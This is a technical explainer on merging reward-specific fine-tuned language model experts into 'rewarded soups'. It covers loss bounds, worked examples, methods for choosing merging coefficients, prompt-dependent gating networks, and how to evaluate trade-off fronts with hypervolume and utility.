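Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

The number ηᵢ is the curvature, and a larger value means a steeper hill. To find the best model for a user, set the derivative of the utility Σᵢ μᵢRᵢ to zero. The solution is

θ* = Σᵢ μᵢηᵢθᵢ / Σᵢ μᵢηᵢ.

This is a weighted average of the experts, so the soup contains the best model for every preference vector. But the right coefficients are proportional to μᵢηᵢ, so setting λ = μ is correct only if all the rewards are equally steep. If a user cares equally about two rewards and one is four times as steep as the other, the expert for the steeper reward should get 80% of the weight, because moving away from that expert lowers the reward more.

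Real networks are far more sensitive to some changes than to others, so Rame and colleagues also consider two rewards whose curvature varies by direction. Let μ be the user's weight on reward 2 and λ the coefficient of expert 2. Each direction j now has its own ideal coefficient,

λʲ = μη₂ʲ / ( (1 − μ)η₁ʲ + μη₂ʲ ).

In this model, the best soup can fall short of the best possible model only because a soup has to use one λ for all directions. If the two rewards have the same curvature in each direction, the ideal λ is the same in every direction, and the best soup matches the best possible model.

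Otherwise, the possible loss grows with M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. Let Δ₁ be the amount by which expert 1 beats expert 2 on reward 1, and Δ₂ the amount by which expert 2 beats expert 1 on reward 2. With the best choice of λ, the loss in utility is at most

μ²(1 − μ)² (MΔ₁ − Δ₂)(MΔ₂ − Δ₁) / [ ( μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M ) ( (1 − μ)Δ₁ + μΔ₂ ) ].

When the user cares equally about both rewards and Δ₁ = Δ₂ = Δ, the bound simplifies to Δ(M − 1)² / 4(M + 1)².

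| Largest curvature ratio M | Maximum loss of the best soup |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 Δ |
| 4 | 0.09 Δ |
| 10 | 0.17 Δ |
| Very large | 0.25 Δ |

For comparison, suppose that each expert scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. The midpoint of the two has a utility of 0.75. With M = 2, the best possible model could reach at most 0.78, so the soup would be nearly optimal. With a very large M, the bound only limits the best possible model's utility to 1, which was already obvious.

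M is a worst case over billions of directions, so it is probably large for a real network, which would make the bound of little numerical use. The exact loss is more reassuring. It sums the squared gap between λ and λʲ over all directions, weighting each direction by its curvature and by the squared distance between the experts along it. A direction with an extreme curvature ratio therefore adds nothing to the loss if the experts do not differ along it.

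Rame and colleagues use the bound to explain why soups do worse with opposed rewards. They expect such rewards to differ more in curvature, which would raise M. This is plausible but indirect, since two rewards can be maximised by very different models and still have similar curvatures. Under the quadratic model, there would then be no loss, however far apart the experts are. Any loss would arise because the experts are too far apart for a quadratic to approximate the reward well.

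Allowing more than one coefficient per expert can reduce the loss. Rame and colleagues suggest a merging method that estimates the curvature for every weight, though this is hard to compute for billions of weights. Kong and colleagues let the coefficients differ between layers and show that this can reach combinations of rewards that a single λ cannot. With three experts and 32 layers, their approach requires setting 64 numbers, compared with two for an ordinary soup.

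### A worked example

*Bone Soups* includes an example small enough to solve by hand. The "network" has two weights, x and y, and there are two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

Expert 1 is at (1, 1) and expert 2 is at (3, −1), where their rewards reach the maximum of zero. The two rewards are equally steep in x, but r₂ is four times as steep in y, so M = 4. The user cares equally about both rewards, so μ = (0.5, 0.5).

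The best possible model has x = 2, halfway between the experts, because the curvatures in x are equal. It has y = −0.6, which is 80% of the way to expert 2. No soup has both values, because all soups lie on the line (1 + 2λ, 1 − 2λ), where λ is the coefficient of expert 2. On this line r₁ = −8λ² and r₂ = −20(1 − λ)², so the utility is −4λ² − 10(1 − λ)², which is highest at λ = 5/7.

| Model | x | y | r₁ | r₂ | Utility |
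|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −20 | −10.00 |
| Expert 2 | 3 | −1 | −8 | 0 | −4.00 |
| Midpoint, λ = μ | 2 | 0 | −2 | −5 | −3.50 |
| Best soup, λ = 5/7 | 2.43 | −0.43 | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Best possible model | 2 | −0.6 | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |

The midpoint falls short of the best possible model by 0.90. Of this, 0.64 comes from using the wrong coefficient and only 0.26 from being confined to the line between the experts. The bound for the second part, with Δ₁ = 8 and Δ₂ = 20, is

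(1/16 × 12 × 72) / (6.25 × 14) ≈ 0.62,

which is more than twice the actual loss.

*Bone Soups* uses the example to argue that merging single-reward experts does not give the best model, and that developers should train the experts on mixtures of rewards. The first claim is correct, but the comparison is with the midpoint, which makes the experts look worse than they are. Choosing a better λ for the same two experts would recover about 70% of the shortfall without any more training.

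The example also shows that the connectivity hypothesis can hold when the Pareto hypothesis fails. The midpoint scores −2 and −5, well above the averages of the experts' scores (−4 and −10), which satisfies the connectivity hypothesis. But the model at (1.6, −0.26) scores about −1.95 and −4.15, better than the midpoint on both rewards, so the midpoint is not Pareto-optimal.

### The link to averaging predictions

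Another explanation of why averaging works does not require the experts to be at the top of a hill. An older technique called ensembling averages the predictions of several models. When the experts' weights are close together, averaging the weights gives nearly the same result as averaging the predictions.

To see why, write f(x, θ) for the network's output on input x, and approximate each expert's output starting from the merged model:

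f(x, θᵢ) ≈ f(x, θ(λ)) + ∇f · (θᵢ − θ(λ))

When we average over the experts with coefficients λᵢ, the gradient terms cancel because the merged model's weights are the λ-weighted average of the experts' weights. The experts' weighted average prediction is therefore the merged model's prediction plus an error that grows with the squared distance between the experts, so halving that distance cuts the error to about a quarter.

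For a language model, averaging predictions also has a good justification of its own. The previous section gave the formula for an ideal expert trained with a KL penalty: πᵢ ∝ π₀ exp(rᵢ/β). Raise each expert's probabilities to the power μᵢ and multiply them together. Since the μᵢ sum to one, the result is

Πᵢ πᵢ^μᵢ ∝ π₀ exp( Σᵢ μᵢrᵢ / β ),

and this is exactly the ideal policy for a user with preference vector μ. Multiplying powers of probabilities is the same as averaging their logarithms, so a system that averages the experts' log-probabilities gets the best policy with λ = μ. *PoEM* (2026) derives a more general version and points out that such a combination uses the rewards the experts actually learned, which may differ from the ones their developers intended.

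This kind of average favours replies to which all the experts assign a reasonable probability. Suppose a risky question has three possible replies: a refusal, a safer suggestion and a full answer. The harmless expert gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the helpful expert gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. An ordinary average of the probabilities is 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, so the system would usually give either a refusal or a full answer. Averaging the logarithms gives 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, which makes the safer suggestion the most likely reply. If a soup behaves in roughly this way, it can find compromises instead of imitating one expert at random.

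How closely a soup follows this ideal depends on three approximations. It treats the trained experts as ideal ones, applies a formula for whole replies to a model that chooses one token at a time, and assumes the experts' weights are close enough for the gradient argument to work. Rame and colleagues checked the last assumption in captioning. Averaging the weights worked well enough to be useful, but averaging the predictions did better, though it required running two networks.

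Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes a model in simple ways, which would help averaging work. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, their weights and token-level outputs changed almost linearly during training. This held for several algorithms and for models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, found that a LoRA adapter mostly pushes a model's internal activity in one fixed direction, whatever the input. Replacing each adapter with a constant push kept 85% of its benefit on average across 18 models. Averaging two such adapters would mostly mean averaging two fixed pushes, which seems much less likely to break a network than mixing two complicated sets of changes. Neither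 result concerns the line between experts trained on competing rewards, so this support is indirect.

The approximation breaks down if the weights move far enough. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, tried negative coefficients, which move the model past one expert and away from the other. With coefficients of 5 and −4, the merged model repeated a single word, while mixing the two experts' predictions during generation still produced sentences. A rewarded soup avoids this region by keeping every λᵢ at zero or above.

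### Why there is no general guarantee

Shi and colleagues also object to the theory behind rewarded soups, partly with a counterexample that resembles the swapped hidden units above. An attention layer, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, multiplies the outputs of two weight matrices, Q and K. If you reverse the sign of both matrices, the two minus signs cancel and the model behaves exactly as before. But if you average this model equally with one whose matrices are nearly the same except for the sign, both Q and K end up close to zero, and the layer gives nearly equal weight to all the tokens it attends to.

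They tested this with two T5-large models, one trained for relevance and the other for factual accuracy. Averaging the weights normally did about as well as mixing the predictions. After they reversed the signs in the last two layers of one model, the averaged model became noticeably worse, although neither original model's behaviour had changed.

Experts fine-tuned from a common starting point should not differ by such reversals. To reverse a matrix, training would have to replace every entry with its negative, a change twice as large as the matrix itself. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate and a KL penalty will hardly move the weights that far. A low-rank adapter usually cannot do it at all, because the change must have the same rank as the matrix, which is normally far higher than 64. The counterexample shows why a shared start is necessary, but a developer following the recipe is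 unlikely to encounter it.

Shi and colleagues also prove a theorem about f-divergences, a large family of measures that includes KL divergence. Any f-divergence could serve as the penalty in training, but for almost all of them, there are cases where no average of the experts is the best policy for some preference vector. This contradicts the Pareto hypothesis as a general claim, and it is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on reversed signs.

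Their proof for the KL penalty uses a very small network. The starting model gives each of three possible replies a probability of one third. Reward i is 1 for reply i and 0 for the others, and β = 1. The network has three hidden units, followed by a layer that turns them into a score for each reply. Expert i sets hidden unit i to 1 and connects it to reply i with a weight of 1. In the merged model, both numbers shrink to λᵢ, so reply i gets a score of λᵢ². As in the adapter formula, the square appears because the model multiplies two factors that were averaged separately.

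For a user with μ = (0, 1/3, 2/3), the ideal policy has scores of t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3, where t can be any number because adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities. In a soup, each score is the square of a coefficient, so t cannot be negative and the coefficients must be √t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3). These add up to at least √(1/3) + √(2/3) ≈ 1.39, but the coefficients must sum to one, so no soup gives this user the ideal policy.

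The loss in this case is small, though. On utility minus the KL penalty, the starting model scores 0.333, the soup with λ = μ scores 0.365 and the ideal policy scores 0.370, so the soup gets 87% of the possible improvement.

The failure also depends on where the experts store what they have learned. Suppose all three used hidden unit 1 and differed only in which reply they connected it to. They would behave exactly as before, but the merged scores would be λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, and setting λ = μ would give the ideal policy for every user. Similarly, Shi and colleagues note that if the experts differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their predictions. Starting from the same weights probably makes experts more likely to use the same parts of a network for similar purposes, but it does not ensure this, and real experts differ in many layers.

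"Almost all" in the theorem refers to the penalties, not to the models. For almost every penalty there is at least one bad case, but the theorem doesn't show how common bad cases are in practice or how far soups fall short in them. It rules out a general proof that soups are optimal, though soups may still come close to optimal on most tasks. Shi and colleagues add that even where the soup contains the best model, the coefficients that produce it can depend on μ in a complicated way, so a developer who sets λ = μ may miss it.

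## Choosing the coefficients for a wanted balance

A developer can turn a user's preference vector μ into merging coefficients λ by setting λ equal to μ, calculating λ from the experts' scores, or trying many soups and keeping the best. The result of each method depends on how the rewards are scaled, because μ has no fixed meaning until the rewards share a scale.

### Putting the rewards on one scale

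Suppose a user says that helpfulness and harmlessness matter equally. The standard deviation is 0.2 for the helpfulness scores and 10 for the harmlessness scores.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Utility from raw scores | Utility after dividing by the standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 20 | 10.45 | 3.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 24 | 12.25 | 2.45 |

Model B wins when the raw scores get equal weights, although it leads in harmlessness by less than half a standard deviation and model A leads in helpfulness by two. Those equal weights are equivalent to weights of about 2% for helpfulness and 98% for harmlessness on scores divided by their standard deviations. If the divided scores get equal weights instead, model A wins.

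The scales of real reward models differ less than this, but enough to affect the balance. Kong and colleagues found that helpfulness scores on the Beaver safety task ranged from about −20 to 25, and safety scores from about −47 to 32. Weighting those raw scores equally is the same as giving helpfulness a weight of 0.36 and safety 0.64 after both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

There is more than one reasonable way to rescale the rewards. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed on data set aside for this. Kong and colleagues set the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1 across all the methods they compare, so adding one very bad method can change what μ = (0.5, 0.5) means. Dividing by the standard deviation is probably safer, and the developer should fix the scale before asking anyone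 for a preference.

The same problem affects training on several rewards at once. *ParetoSlider* (2026), which trains image generators to follow a preference vector, proves that rescaling only the weighted total distorts the requested balance, because rewards with more variance get too much influence. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rescales each reward before adding them up, but finds that a model still often concentrates on the easiest reward, whatever the weights. Putting the rewards on a common scale gives μ a clear meaning, but it doesn't make them equally easy to improve.

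### Copying or calculating

Setting λ = μ requires no extra computation, and *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* suggests it as a simpler alternative to optimising λ. The main evidence for it is the captioning experiment in which Rame and colleagues merged an expert for BLEU1 with one for ROUGE. Setting λ = μ and choosing λ on separate data were both close to optimal across the range of preferences.

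The quadratic model gives a more precise rule for two experts. Let μ be the user's weight on reward 2 and λ the coefficient of expert 2. Let Δ₁ be the amount of reward 1 lost by swapping expert 1 for expert 2, and Δ₂ the amount of reward 2 lost by the opposite swap. A soup then falls short of expert 1 by Δ₁λ² on reward 1, and of expert 2 by Δ₂(1 − λ)² on reward 2. The user's combined loss is

(1 − μ)Δ₁λ² + μΔ₂(1 − λ)²,

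and it is smallest when

λ = μΔ₂ / ( (1 − μ)Δ₁ + μΔ₂ ).

To calculate λ, the developer needs only both experts' scores on both rewards, not the curvatures. A developer who scored the experts before merging already has these numbers. In the two-reward example from *Bone Soups*, Δ₁ = 8, Δ₂ = 20 and μ = 0.5, so λ = 10 / (4 + 10) = 5/7, which gives the best soup.

If Δ₁ = Δ₂, the rule reduces to λ = μ. A developer can therefore make λ = μ correct, within the quadratic model, by scaling each reward so that its own expert scores 1 and the other expert scores 0. In the *Bone Soups* example, this means dividing the rewards by 8 and 20. A user who then asks for equal weights gets λ = 1/2 instead of 5/7, because the weights now apply to the rescaled rewards.

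This might explain the captioning result. Rame and colleagues describe a scale for those scores that puts the starting network at 1 and the worst model at 0. If they applied the preferences to scores on that scale, Δ₁ and Δ₂ were probably similar.

The rule assumes that each expert is the best possible model for its own reward, which is often untrue. For example, Jang, Campos and Qi's efficiency expert beat their conciseness expert on conciseness. For a user who cares equally about both, the rule gives the conciseness expert a coefficient of about −0.33, and it makes sense to leave that expert out.

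Rame and colleagues trained image generators on two aesthetic rewards, ava and cafe. Soups with 10% or 20% of the cafe expert scored higher on ava than the ava expert did. Even a user who cares only about ava should therefore get a soup that includes some of the cafe expert, but both copying the user's preference weights and using the closed-form rule would set that expert's coefficient to zero.

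Copying also assumes that each expert was trained on a single reward. If the experts were trained on fixed mixes of rewards, λ must be chosen to undo the mixing. *Merge and Guide* (2025) gives the formula.

### Searching

The most general method, used in the basic recipe, is to test many soups on validation prompts. With coefficients in steps of 0.1, there are 11 candidates for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Rame and colleagues also describe drawing the candidates at random.

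A search requires no theory about the shape of the rewards and works for any preference that a program can score. In the captioning experiment, the best soups for BLEU2 were close to the BLEU1 expert, although no expert was trained on BLEU2. The developer can also store each soup's average scores, so choosing a soup for a new user takes only a lookup.

The compute needed to evaluate candidates becomes a problem with many experts. In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) needed 4 to 5 GPU-hours to evaluate 36 merged models on five benchmarks. At that rate, 1,001 candidates would take about 110 to 145 GPU-hours, similar to the 152 that Kong and colleagues used to train all their experts.

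Jeong and colleagues reduce the computation by evaluating only each expert alone and each equal mixture of two. For T experts, this takes T(T + 1)/2 evaluations, exactly enough to determine a quadratic function of the coefficients. An optimiser then finds its maximum without running any more models.

In the *Bone Soups* example, the two experts have utilities of −10 and −4, and their midpoint has −3.5. The only quadratic through these three values is

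−10 + 20λ − 14λ²,

which again peaks at λ = 5/7. Unlike the closed-form rule, this fit doesn't require either expert to be the best model for its own reward.

| Procedure | Models to evaluate for 2, 3 and 5 experts | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Copy μ | 0, 0, 0 | The rewards are equally steep |
| Closed-form rule | 2 (two experts only) | The rewards are quadratic, with each expert at its own peak |
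| Quadratic fit | 3, 6, 15 | The scores are roughly quadratic in λ |
| Grid with steps of 0.1 | 11, 66, 1,001 | There are enough validation prompts to tell the candidates apart |

Jeong and colleagues tested the fit on eight experts in skills such as mathematics, coding and translation. They predicted the average benchmark score for each of 150 new mixtures of all eight experts. The predicted and actual rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.94 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B. The predicted scores were typically off by one to two points out of 100.

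The choice of mixtures mattered most when there were few of them. With 36 random mixtures, the correlations were only 0.47 and 0.33. A more cautious fitting method raised them to 0.85 and 0.76. For Gemma, however, 60 random mixtures gave better predictions than the 36 chosen ones.

Jeong and colleagues also compared the fit with *MAP* (2024), an earlier method that evaluates random mixtures, fits a quadratic to each metric and estimates the whole Pareto front. The models they selected with 36 evaluations beat those MAP found with 45 in all four comparisons. But methods that let the coefficients add up to more than one did better on Llama's selection benchmarks.

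These results are less encouraging for a rewarded soup than for a single all-round model, because Jeong and colleagues predicted an average over five skills, in which errors can cancel out. A user who cares mostly about one reward needs a good prediction for that reward, but the correlation for Gemma's mathematics scores was −0.24. Users would be wise to measure a few soups near the predicted best one before choosing.

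Another option is to learn the relation between μ and λ, as *RecSoup* (2026) does for recommender systems. In its experiments, using μ directly instead consistently produced merged models that covered less of the space of possible scores.

### When the best soup is almost a single expert

Beaver is a harder test of λ = μ than captioning because its two goals, helpfulness and safety, often conflict. Kong and colleagues report each soup's utility and its largest weighted shortfall from a perfect score. Solving for the two underlying scores gives approximately the following values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

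| Coefficient of the helpful expert | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The scores change mostly between coefficients of 0.3 and 0.6, so they don't follow the quadratic model. The connectivity hypothesis also fails. When the helpful expert's coefficient is 0.2, the soup scores only 0.08 on helpfulness, but the weighted average of the experts' scores is at least 0.20.

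The closed-form rule would give almost exactly λ = μ here, because each expert loses about 0.9 on the other's reward. But for a user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.4 and safety 0.6, the soup with λ = μ has a utility of 0.56, while the soup that gives the helpful expert a weight of 0.1 has a utility of 0.60. Picking the best of the 11 soups for each of the 11 preferences would raise the average utility from 0.750 to about 0.765.

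In all of these soups, helpfulness and safety add up to between 1.01 and 1.05, so the soups lie near a straight line between the two experts. On a straight line, a weighted sum is highest at one end. A search that maximises utility will therefore give someone with a slight preference for safety a model that refuses nearly everything, which I doubt is what most people mean when they weight helpfulness and safety 40/60.

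Shen and colleagues found the same tendency in a test with 21 captioning experts. They estimated simulated users' weights from choices between captions, then compared the merge with λ = μ to the highest-utility candidate among the single experts, their uniform average and 20 random merges. That candidate was always a single expert, and its estimated utility was higher than that of the λ = μ merge in 125 of 126 cases.

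They then ran a similar comparison on summaries of radiology reports, asking the simulated users which they preferred. Here the win rate against the uniform average was 22 to 54 percentage points higher for the λ = μ merges than for the highest-utility candidates.

The two tests used different tasks, so they don't prove that users dislike the models with the highest utility. Twenty random merges are far too few to search the mixtures of 21 experts. The gap was smallest when Shen and colleagues had the most feedback, which suggests errors in the estimated weights caused part of it. A small error in μ can change which expert is picked, but it only slightly changes a merge with λ = μ.

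Still, a higher weighted sum may not mean a happier user. When two rewards conflict sharply, it may be better to look for the smallest weighted shortfall, or for the most helpful soup above some minimum level of safety. On Beaver, the smallest shortfall for a user who weights both rewards equally is at a coefficient of 0.4, where the soup scores 0.37 for helpfulness and 0.68 for safety.

### A different λ for every prompt

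All these procedures use the same λ for every prompt. Kong and colleagues argue that the best λ depends on the prompt, even for the same user. For example, a question about holiday destinations carries little risk, so λ can favour helpfulness with almost no loss of safety. A question about burgling a house requires more weight on the safety expert.

To estimate how much this matters, they ran an oracle test, which uses information a real system wouldn't have. For each prompt, they generated replies with many values of λ, scored them and kept the λ whose reply had the highest utility. They compared the average result with that of λ = μ.

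| Task | Largest gain for any μ | Average gain over all μ tested |
|---|---|---|
| Safety questions (Beaver) | 13.1% | 7% |
| Assistant | 19.3% | 10% |
| Summaries | 24.7% | 16% |

Kong and colleagues attribute these gains to adapting λ to the prompt, but some of the improvement has other causes, including the weak baseline of λ = μ. The largest gain on Beaver is for μ = (0.4, 0.6), where using the soup at 0.1 for every prompt would raise utility by about 8%. The two figures use different scales, so the comparison is rough, but a test against the best fixed λ would have been more informative.

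Chance also helps the oracle, because it chooses after every reply has been scored. The published settings turn random sampling off, so each merged model gives one fixed reply to a prompt. But a tiny change in λ can alter an early word and with it the rest of the reply, which changes the score for reasons unrelated to the balance between rewards. If 11 values of λ are equally good for a prompt and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score will be about 0.08 above average. The largest gain on Beaver was about the same size, at 0.077.

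The results for users who care about only one reward suggest that this effect is substantial in some tasks. These users have no trade-off to adjust, so the expert for their reward should already suit them. The oracle still improved on that expert by 19.0% for one of the summary rewards, but by only 1.5% for safety on Beaver. Some of the larger gain may be real, since an expert isn't necessarily the best model for every prompt.

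A fairer test is to choose λ from the prompt alone, before seeing any replies, and then score the result on new prompts.

### Evolving networks that set the coefficients

The method that Kong and colleagues propose, Evolutionary Soups, does roughly this. They keep all the experts loaded as adapters and add a small gating network, which sets the coefficients while the model runs. At each layer, it reads the model's internal activity h and chooses a coefficient for each expert. The layer's feed-forward part then outputs

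FFN(h) + Σᵢ λᵢ(h) Δᵢ(h),

where FFN is the frozen original and Δᵢ is the change made by expert i. The coefficients still add up to one, and the network can set some of them to exactly zero. It has about one million weights, and all 32 layers share them.

The gating network does not receive μ as an input. Instead, Kong and colleagues evolve a collection of gating networks that strike different balances.

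1. Start with 20 random gating networks for two rewards, or 40 for three.
2. Make new networks by combining the weights of two parents and adding random noise to some of them.
3. Score parents and offspring on a fresh batch of 1,024 prompts, and discard every network that another one beats.
4. From the rest, repeatedly keep the network that adds most to the range of reward combinations already covered, until the collection is full.
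5. Repeat for 30 generations on Beaver, 80 on summaries or 105 on the assistant task.

When a user supplies μ, the system picks the gating network whose stored scores give the highest utility.

A network has to do well on many fresh batches to survive for long, so it is less likely to succeed through the kind of luck that helped the oracle. This protection is weaker for networks created near the end, which are tested on fewer batches. Kong and colleagues also tried requiring good results on both past and current batches, but that favoured old networks and gave a worse front. Training the evolved networks further with PPO improved some and made others worse.

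On test prompts, the evolved networks' average utility was higher than that of soups with λ = μ by 3.5% on Beaver, 4.3% on the assistant task and 9.8% on summaries. This is roughly half the oracle's average gain. Part of the advantage again comes from using λ = μ as the baseline. On Beaver, the best fixed λ would already have given about 0.765, compared with 0.776 for the evolved networks.

The evolved networks have a clearer advantage for users who want a compromise. On Beaver with equal weights, the network with the smallest shortfall scored about 0.6 or more on both rewards, while none of the 11 soups, each made with a single λ from the grid, reached 0.4 on both.

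Kong and colleagues ran ablations, in which they changed one part of the method at a time, on Beaver with two base models.

| Version | Utility, LLaMA-2-7B | Utility, Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.776 | 0.806 |
| Different rule for keeping networks varied | 0.771 | 0.802 |
| One λ per prompt, shared by all layers | 0.750 | 0.804 |
| Gating trained by gradient descent | 0.743 | 0.797 |

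They conclude that evolution and separate coefficients for each layer are both decisive. The case for evolution is reasonable, but the gradient-descent figures come from another method, HoE, which also trains its gating differently.

The evidence for giving each layer its own λ is weaker. With Qwen, sharing one λ across the layers lowered utility by only 0.0015, though it also narrowed the range of trade-offs a little. With LLaMA, sharing lowered utility much more, but the shared version did no better than plain soups with λ = μ. A gating network could have output a good fixed λ regardless of the prompt, which would have given a utility of about 0.765. The search therefore probably failed to find the best shared networks, so the LLaMA comparison may exaggerate the benefit of separate layers.

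Evolving the networks took 30 GPU-hours for Beaver, 120 for summaries and 200 for the assistant task, not counting the time to train the experts. Most of that time was spent generating and scoring replies. The developer only has to evolve the networks once to cover every preference, but more rewards would need a larger collection of networks.

Running the model also takes more compute, which Kong and colleagues put at N times that of a merged soup for N experts. The experts share their frozen weights, though, so a careful implementation could probably use less. Because the coefficients change with the input and the layer, there is no single merged set of weights to save or distribute, and anyone running the model needs the base model, all the adapters and the gating network.

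## Measuring the trade-off front

A developer measures a soup's trade-off front by merging the experts at several values of λ, scoring each merged model with every reward on the same prompts, and plotting one point per model. The developer's choices in these steps can change the front substantially, and sometimes change which method looks best.

### The test protocol

For two experts, the usual sweep sets λ to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, as in the experiments of Rame and colleagues. For three experts, *Bone Soups* used all 66 combinations in steps of 0.1, and Kong and colleagues used 21 in steps of 0.2. Equal steps in λ can produce very unequal changes in behaviour. On Beaver, the step from 0.4 to 0.5 covers about 40% of the distance between the two ends of the front. A sensible approach is to start with an even sweep, then add settings wherever neighbouring points on the front are far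 apart.

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same problem in a system that mixes the experts' predictions instead of their parameters. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the system gave nearly the same answer with equal weights on the rewards as with all the weight on one reward, but a clearly different answer with weights of about 0.7 and 0.3.

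Developers should use validation prompts to choose which models are on the front, then plot those models' scores on test prompts. If a developer instead scores 66 models on the test prompts and keeps those that no other model beats, some will have scored well by chance, so the front will look better than it is. For the same reason, developers should not use test prompts to choose checkpoints or λ.

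The number of prompts determines how small a difference the test can detect. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over Beaver's 834 test prompts has a standard error of 0.007. With 50 prompts, it would be 0.028. Helpfulness on Beaver rises by less than 0.02 between λ = 0.8 and λ = 0.9, so a test with 50 prompts could easily get the order wrong. Testing every model on the same prompts reduces the noise in comparisons, because a hard prompt tends to lower all the scores. If the models sample their replies at random, averaging over a few replies per prompt also reduces the noise, though adding prompts usually helps more.

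None of this accounts for luck in training. Kong and colleagues trained a separate MORL model for each preference. The model for a user who cares only about safety had the same task and published PPO settings as the safety expert, but it scored 0.65 for safety and the expert scored 0.96. They ran soups and their own method with three random seeds and every other method once. Their settings list the seeds under text generation, so all three runs may have used the same experts. A better test would train each expert at least three times and plot a separate front for each seed, since an average could hide a failed run.

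The plots should cover all the training rewards and at least one measure of quality that no expert was trained on. If the rewards are helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, a plot of only the first two can mislead, because a model that scores worse than its neighbours on both may still be on the front if it is funnier. The developer should therefore compare models on all three rewards before excluding any from the front.

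Because the true front is unknown, Rame and colleagues used MORL runs as the reference, though for some tasks they could do only one run, with equal weights. Kim and colleagues likewise define the best possible result as whatever the available training procedure achieves. Other models can beat such a reference, as the failed safety run shows for the MORL runs that Kong and colleagues call an upper bound. It is safer to pool the models from all the methods and use the best of them as the reference front.

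### The straight line between the experts

A test of the connectivity hypothesis is to plot each reward against λ and draw a straight line between the two experts' scores. If the hypothesis holds, every merged model should lie on or above the line for both rewards.

A developer could get the average scores on this line without merging, by sending each prompt to one of the two experts at random and choosing expert 2 with probability λ. A soup that falls below the line on both rewards is worse than this random choice.

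The hypothesis compares scores at the same λ, so a plot of one reward against the other cannot test it without showing which λ produced each point. Rame and colleagues take such a plot, without these labels, as support for the hypothesis because the front lies above the straight line between the experts. The Beaver soups lie close to this line even though they fail the hypothesis. Their average scores are roughly what choosing between the experts at random would give, with a probability other than λ, so merging adds little to the averages on this task.

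### Hypervolume

Hypervolume measures how much of the reward space a set of models dominates. For two rewards, it is the total area covered by the rectangles drawn from a fixed reference point to each model, counting overlaps once.

Suppose three models score (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) on two rewards, and the reference point is (0, 0). The area is 3 units high between 0 and 1 on the first reward, 2 units high between 1 and 2, and 1 unit high between 2 and 3, so the hypervolume is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Without the middle model, the height between 1 and 2 drops to 1, and the hypervolume is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

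If the reference point moves to (−10, −10), the first strip is 11 wide and 13 high, and the next two are each 1 wide and 12 and 11 high. The total is 143 + 12 + 11 = 166, or 165 without the middle model. The middle model adds 1 in both cases, which is a sixth of the smaller total but less than 1% of the larger one.

A distant reference point can even reverse a ranking. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) compares two sets of solutions, one with only the extremes and one with only compromises. Adapted to scores where higher is better, the example gives these hypervolumes:

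| Reference point | Extremes: (0, 5), (5, 0) | Compromises: (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 11 | 19 |
| (−6, −6) | 96 | 94 |

*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses a sensible rule for choosing the reference point. For each objective, the rule takes the worst value among the pooled best solutions from all the methods and subtracts a tenth of the range. On rewards that run from 0 to 1, this gives −0.1, the value that Kong and colleagues use. A developer should fix the point before comparing methods and publish it with the results.

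Hypervolume also depends on the number of models. If the front is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and the reference point is (−0.1, −0.1), eleven evenly spaced models on the line have a hypervolume of 0.66, while three have only 0.46, although the trade-off is the same. *Bone Soups* compares soups with 9 to 11 models on the front to a MORL reference with two or three, which favours the soups. Having more models is an advantage for users, but a comparison of quality should use the same number for each method.

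Some papers invert the measure so that lower is better. Rame and colleagues, for example, report the area between the front and an ideal point. On news summaries, this area was 0.367 for the soup and 0.340 for MORL, so MORL did slightly better.

Despite these problems, a set of models that dominates another always has the higher hypervolume, as *LEMUR* (2026) explains. The other common measures don't guarantee this. The guarantee assumes that the reference point is below all the models, since a model outside the measured region adds nothing to the hypervolume.

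### Mean and worst-case utility

Mean utility is closer to what users experience. *C-MORL* (2024) defines it by taking many preference vectors, finding the best available model for each, and averaging the utilities. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) objects that this assumes users always pick the best model. The alternative is to score the model each user would actually get, for example by setting λ = μ. Reporting both figures is useful because the difference shows how much utility is lost by choosing λ badly.

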